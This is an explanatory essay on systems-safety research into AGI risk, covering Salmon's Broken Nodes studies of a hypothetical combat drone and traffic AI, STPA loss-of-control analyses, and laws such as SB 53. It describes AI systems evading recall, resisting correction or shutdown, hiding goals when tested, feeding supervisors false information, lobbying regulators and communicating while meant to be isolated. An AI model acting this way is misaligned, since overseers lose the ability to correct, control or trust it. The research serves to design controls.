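Salmon, McLean and colleagues had already applied a related method, Broken Nodes, to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022). Broken Nodes extends Work Domain Analysis. The analyst builds the hierarchy, then asks what risk would follow if each element failed. A camera that stops working is a broken node, whereas a working camera whose pictures never reach the control room is a broken link. The hierarchy includes the system's values as well as its equipment, so the analyst can also ask what happens when the system neglects a value.

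Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, applied both Broken Nodes and Broken Links to the aircraft and found five main categories of risk. The examples here are invented to illustrate the categories and are not findings from the study:

- Sub-optimal performance: the aircraft does its job badly, perhaps by mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one.
- Goal alignment: it pursues its goal at the expense of other things that matter, perhaps by destroying the right target when there are civilians beside it.
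- Super-intelligence: it becomes too capable for people to manage, and perhaps anticipates and avoids their attempts to recall it.
- Over-control: the name suggests restrictions so tight that the aircraft can't respond to a threat, though it could also mean an AGI taking too much control away from people.
- Enfeeblement: people come to depend on the system, until perhaps commanders can no longer plan a mission without it.

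Salmon and colleagues think the military's existing design processes can deal with most of the performance risks, but that the other four categories need new controls. They say two of these, goal alignment and super-intelligence, are new to conventional safety management. The 2022 paper helps explain why. It concludes that the most critical risks arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for humans to manage, rather than from poor performance. Conventional safety management largely involves looking for failures and poor performance, and it relies on people being able to understand and correct the system. An aircraft with a badly chosen goal could pass every performance test, and a superintelligent one might prevent people from correcting it.

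The claim of novelty is more convincing for super-intelligence than for goal alignment. Organisations have often pursued one goal at the expense of safety, and Salmon's field has studied such cases for decades. At Tempe, for example, Uber's engineers had disabled a car's emergency braking to give a smoother ride. A machine making that kind of trade-off by itself, perhaps too quickly for anyone to step in, would be new.

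*Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) applies three methods to an imagined combat aircraft and reaches the same main conclusion as the 2022 paper, in almost the same words. The conclusion may therefore not depend on the choice of method. But the same eight people wrote all three papers on the aircraft and the one on MILTON, so the agreement between the papers is weak evidence that another team would conclude the same.

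Most of MILTON's 363 risks are to safety and efficiency, and only 21 involve escape from human control. For the aircraft, however, the researchers consider goals and super-intelligence the most critical problems. These findings can both be right, because the smallest categories may contain the worst outcomes.

Some of the difference probably comes from the methods. The team used Work Domain Analysis to design MILTON but did not apply Broken Nodes, so it never systematically asked what would happen if MILTON neglected one of its values to pursue another. The researchers do raise this possibility in their discussion, suggesting that MILTON might cope with its 37 sub-tasks by discarding some, or by combining them in ways that make no sense to the people working with it. They also think MILTON would likely decide that the road system is too deadly, expensive and polluting, and that it would recommend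 eliminating it. MILTON could reach that conclusion with complete information, so breaking links would not reveal the risk.

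## Designing controls and regulation for AGI

Salmon's team modelled MILTON and the combat drone to work out which controls an AGI would need. Both studies came from a three-year project that Salmon led and the Australian Research Council funded. On the project's web page, the University of the Sunshine Coast lists three groups of controls that the team planned to design and test:

- Controls on designers and developers, so that they create a safe AGI. A rule that developers must analyse a system's hazards before training it would belong here.
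- Controls inside the AGI, such as common sense, morals, decision rules and operating procedures.
- Controls in the wider system, such as regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

Many controls need elements from all three groups. An off switch, for example, works only if developers build one, the AGI lets people use it, and someone outside has the authority to press it. The controls inside the AGI seem the hardest to build, because developers can write operating procedures but have no reliable way to install morals or common sense.

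The project began with the three groups of controls rather than deriving them from its modelling. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Salmon wrote that the team was developing recommendations for a suite of controls, based on the risks it had found in the two imagined systems. In their 2024 study of the combat aircraft, Salmon and colleagues were still proposing work to develop controls in the same three groups. Designers can therefore learn more from the team's modelling about where an AGI needs controls than about which controls would work.

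### Why Salmon wants controls early

People have often made technology safer by fixing it after accidents, as Chapanis did when he fixed the bombers' switches after pilots had crashed. Salmon doesn't think this will work for AGI. In 2023 he and nine colleagues cited Bostrom's argument that controls developed only after an AGI was created would come too late. They thought the early stages of AGI design had arguably begun. The worry is that an AGI able to improve itself could become too capable for a control while people were still designing it, and that one with an unsafe goal could resist correction. Salmon had already called for controls in earlier work. The headline of his 2019 article with Hancock and Carden in The Conversation ends "we need to act now", and Salmon (2022), in *controlling the demon*, a commentary in *Human-Computer Interaction*, writes of an "urgent need for controls".

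This argument is strongest for features that developers have to build into an AGI, such as its goals and whether it allows itself to be shut down. Governments can revise laws and codes of practice later, though the history of road transport suggests they would be slow to do so.

Controls designed early may also not suit the AGI that is eventually built. Those designed for MILTON, a state-owned system, could fit badly with a private company's general-purpose model. Salmon, King and colleagues face a similar problem with military AI in *A framework of human factors methods*. They want designers to apply HFE methods early in a system's life, but say researchers still need to develop methods for the stage at which a military decides what capabilities it needs.

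### How STPA turns a hazard into a requirement

Analysts can use STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's STAMP, on a system that is still only a design. Simon Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), describes it as a way to address risks from organisations, people and operations as well as from technology. Analysts can miss such risks if they examine one component at a time.

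STPA has four steps. In the invented example used here, an AGI sets a city's traffic lights and speed limits, a human supervisor watches it, and a regulator licenses the company that operates it.

The analyst first identifies losses, which are the outcomes people want to prevent, and hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. In this city, the loss is road deaths, and the hazard is that the AGI lets traffic move too fast for people to cross safely.

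The next step is to draw the control structure, which shows what each party controls and what feedback it receives. The regulator can suspend the company's licence and receives a yearly safety report. The supervisor can switch the lights and speed limits to a fixed back-up programme and sees a summary that the AGI writes. The AGI controls the lights and signs and receives camera images.

The analyst then takes each control action and looks for ways it could be unsafe. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give four general types. Applied to the back-up programme, they are:

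- The supervisor doesn't switch to it when traffic is dangerously fast.
- The supervisor switches when nothing is wrong, and the sudden change causes a crash.
- The supervisor switches too late, after a car has hit someone.
- The supervisor hands control back too soon, before anyone has found the fault.

In the last step, the analyst works out why each of these might happen. Suppose the supervisor switches too late. The AGI might include journey times in its summary but leave out near misses, because its designers rewarded it for keeping traffic moving. The supervisor might still notice the danger but need a manager's permission to act, and the manager might hesitate because the company pays a penalty for delays. The regulator wouldn't know about the problem until the yearly report.

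Given these scenarios, the supervisor must receive data on speeds and near misses within a minute, from sensors that the AGI cannot alter, and must be able to start the back-up programme without asking anyone. The regulator must test both in unannounced drills before renewing the licence.

An analyst using Broken Links could also have found the missing data. STPA has an advantage for AGI because it also covers false feedback, such as a misleading plan from MILTON, and commands that people give at the wrong time.

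### What Salmon's group has done with STAMP

Salmon recommended STPA for work on AGI in 2023, but his group does not appear to have published a study that clearly applies it to an AGI. The possible exception is Read and colleagues' 2023 conference paper on the combat aircraft, which used three methods that the abstract doesn't name. Read and colleagues' STAMP model of Australian roads, also from 2023, helped the team design MILTON. However, it models today's road system, so it describes the existing controls that would apply to an AGI rather than the controls an AGI would need.

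The group has gone further with ordinary drones. In *Towards safer skies*, Jackson, Salmon and Read used STAMP to evaluate Australia's safety system for remotely piloted aircraft and found gaps at every level. They set out the control actions and feedback needed to fill those gaps, and identified a national strategy for these aircraft as a key control. The group promised much the same for AGI, using a model of the whole system to propose controls. Drones were an easier case because they and the authorities responsible for them already existed, and because drones don't try to evade regulation, whereas an AGI might.

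### Regulation as one control among many

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Salmon hoped that a pause would give human factors and ergonomics (HFE) a chance to contribute. The companies did not pause, and six months would have given HFE little time, since the discipline's own project on AGI was planned to take three years.

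Salmon set out his views on governance more fully in his February 2025 article on five comforting myths about AI. He had just attended an AI safety conference in Paris, where governments met the following week for a summit that critics said put commercial opportunities ahead of safety. He rejects the beliefs that AGI is only science fiction, that current AI needs little attention, that it isn't clever enough to be hard to control, that regulation will be sufficient, and that the risk comes from the AI alone.

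Salmon calls regulation crucial, but wants it to work alongside standards, training, performance measurement, security controls, and systems for reporting incidents and learning from them. He considers the EU's AI Act a step in the right direction, but thinks the mechanisms behind it still need a lot of work. These views follow from how he explains accidents. At Tempe, a law requiring permits would have helped, but someone would still have had to check how Uber supervised its drivers.

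He also argues that controls must cover all the interactions in a system, and that interactions between AI systems will matter more as companies deploy more autonomous agents. A later incident supports his argument, though the comparison is not his. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated.

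"All interactions" is too broad to guide action, because no regulator could write a control for every link in a network as large as MILTON's. Salmon's article has no method for choosing which interactions to control. STPA helps narrow them down, because the analyst starts from a few losses and keeps only the interactions that could lead to them.

### Other researchers apply STPA to loss of control

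AI safety researchers have also started to use STPA, apparently independently of Salmon. Barrett and colleagues' paper and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) both build directly on Leveson's work, and neither cites Salmon.

Barrett and colleagues examine how an AI could undermine each part of a simple arrangement in which a person controls a system that contains the AI. The AI may recognise when it is being tested and hide its real goals, so that the person wrongly believes it is safe. It may send back false information. It may also tamper with the system that checks who is giving orders, and treat its own controller as an imposter. Other failures start with people. An organisation that depends on an AI may be unwilling to switch it off, and a government may relax its rules after a few years in which problems were avoided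 only by luck.

Barrett and colleagues turn these possibilities into a table of prompts for analysts, and try it on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI reads chat messages for signs of a bomb plot. They report that the table was easy to apply, but they tested it themselves, on a case they had made up. They also leave out management and regulators, groups of interacting AI agents, and AI that improves itself, which are most of the things Salmon worries about. They treat it as an open question whether their approach would work for AGI at all.

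Carlucci and colleagues study a case closer to current practice, an AI company whose own agents write its internal code. They built this composite company from developers' public documents, laws and research. Using STPA, they identify the danger that the safety team orders an agent to shut down only after it has done harm. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the company's decision procedure may have taken too long. This can happen even if nobody breaks a rule and every component works.

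They also use two other methods. A systematic search for gaps in the published plans showed that a named officer can authorise early deployment of a model before a full audit, but the documents name nobody with the matching power to cut deployment back. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never catch anything, and review a growing volume of AI-written code with the same number of people. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard at once, in the slow drift towards danger that Rasmussen described.

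Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't confirm that any of these hazards occurs in practice, because it relies on public documents that describe how companies say they work. They also acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they don't rank the hazards because they lack data on frequency and severity. The MILTON study shares several of these weaknesses. An AI company could check Carlucci and colleagues' findings against its own records now, but nobody can do the same for MILTON's.

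### An AI that rearranges its controllers

All of this assumes that people can stay at the top of the diagram. McLean doubted in 2023 that methods built on a hierarchy would suit future systems, and a very capable AI makes this problem worse. It might deceive its supervisor, lobby the regulator, or become so useful that neither dares to stop it, and the diagram would then still show people in control when they no longer were.

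Barrett and colleagues reply that analysts have already applied STPA to cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of employees. This comparison gives their argument limited support, because employees disagree with one another, report one another's misconduct and work at human speed, and a chief executive relies on all three. Copies of one AI might do none of these things. Barrett and colleagues also accept that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different challenge, and that AI may differ from people in its speed and how far it can scale up deception.

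Their better reply is that trying to design a control structure for an uncontrollable AI may help people see that it can't be controlled, in which case they shouldn't build it. But that depends on analysts being willing to conclude that no control would work, when they could easily draw an arrow marked "shut down" on the control diagram and assume that the AI will obey.

Analysts can partly fix this by diagramming the AI's influence on its controllers as well as their influence on it. Carlucci and colleagues do some of this. In their model, the agent's code becomes part of the material that reviewers and later agents use to judge what is normal, so the agent gradually changes the standard it is tested against. McLean, Salmon and colleagues similarly imagined MILTON lobbying governments. Such diagrams can show routes of influence that people have thought of, but can't rule out one that only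 a more intelligent system would find, so a completed STPA is poor evidence that a superintelligent AI would be safe.

### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, including loss of control. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also protect whistleblowers, submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks.

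Most of these duties are what Salmon would call controls on developers. Incident reporting also belongs to the wider system and is one of the controls he asked for in 2025. The laws specify much less about what goes inside the AI and leave developers a good deal of freedom in designing their safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues add that neither the Californian law nor the European code defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

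Carlucci and colleagues also find that regulators generally don't require evidence that safeguards keep working after a company has described them. Salmon lists performance measurement as a control, but Carlucci and colleagues are more specific about what to measure. They suggest tracking how long staff take to act on an alert, how many exceptions to the rules have built up, and how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check. Companies would publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.
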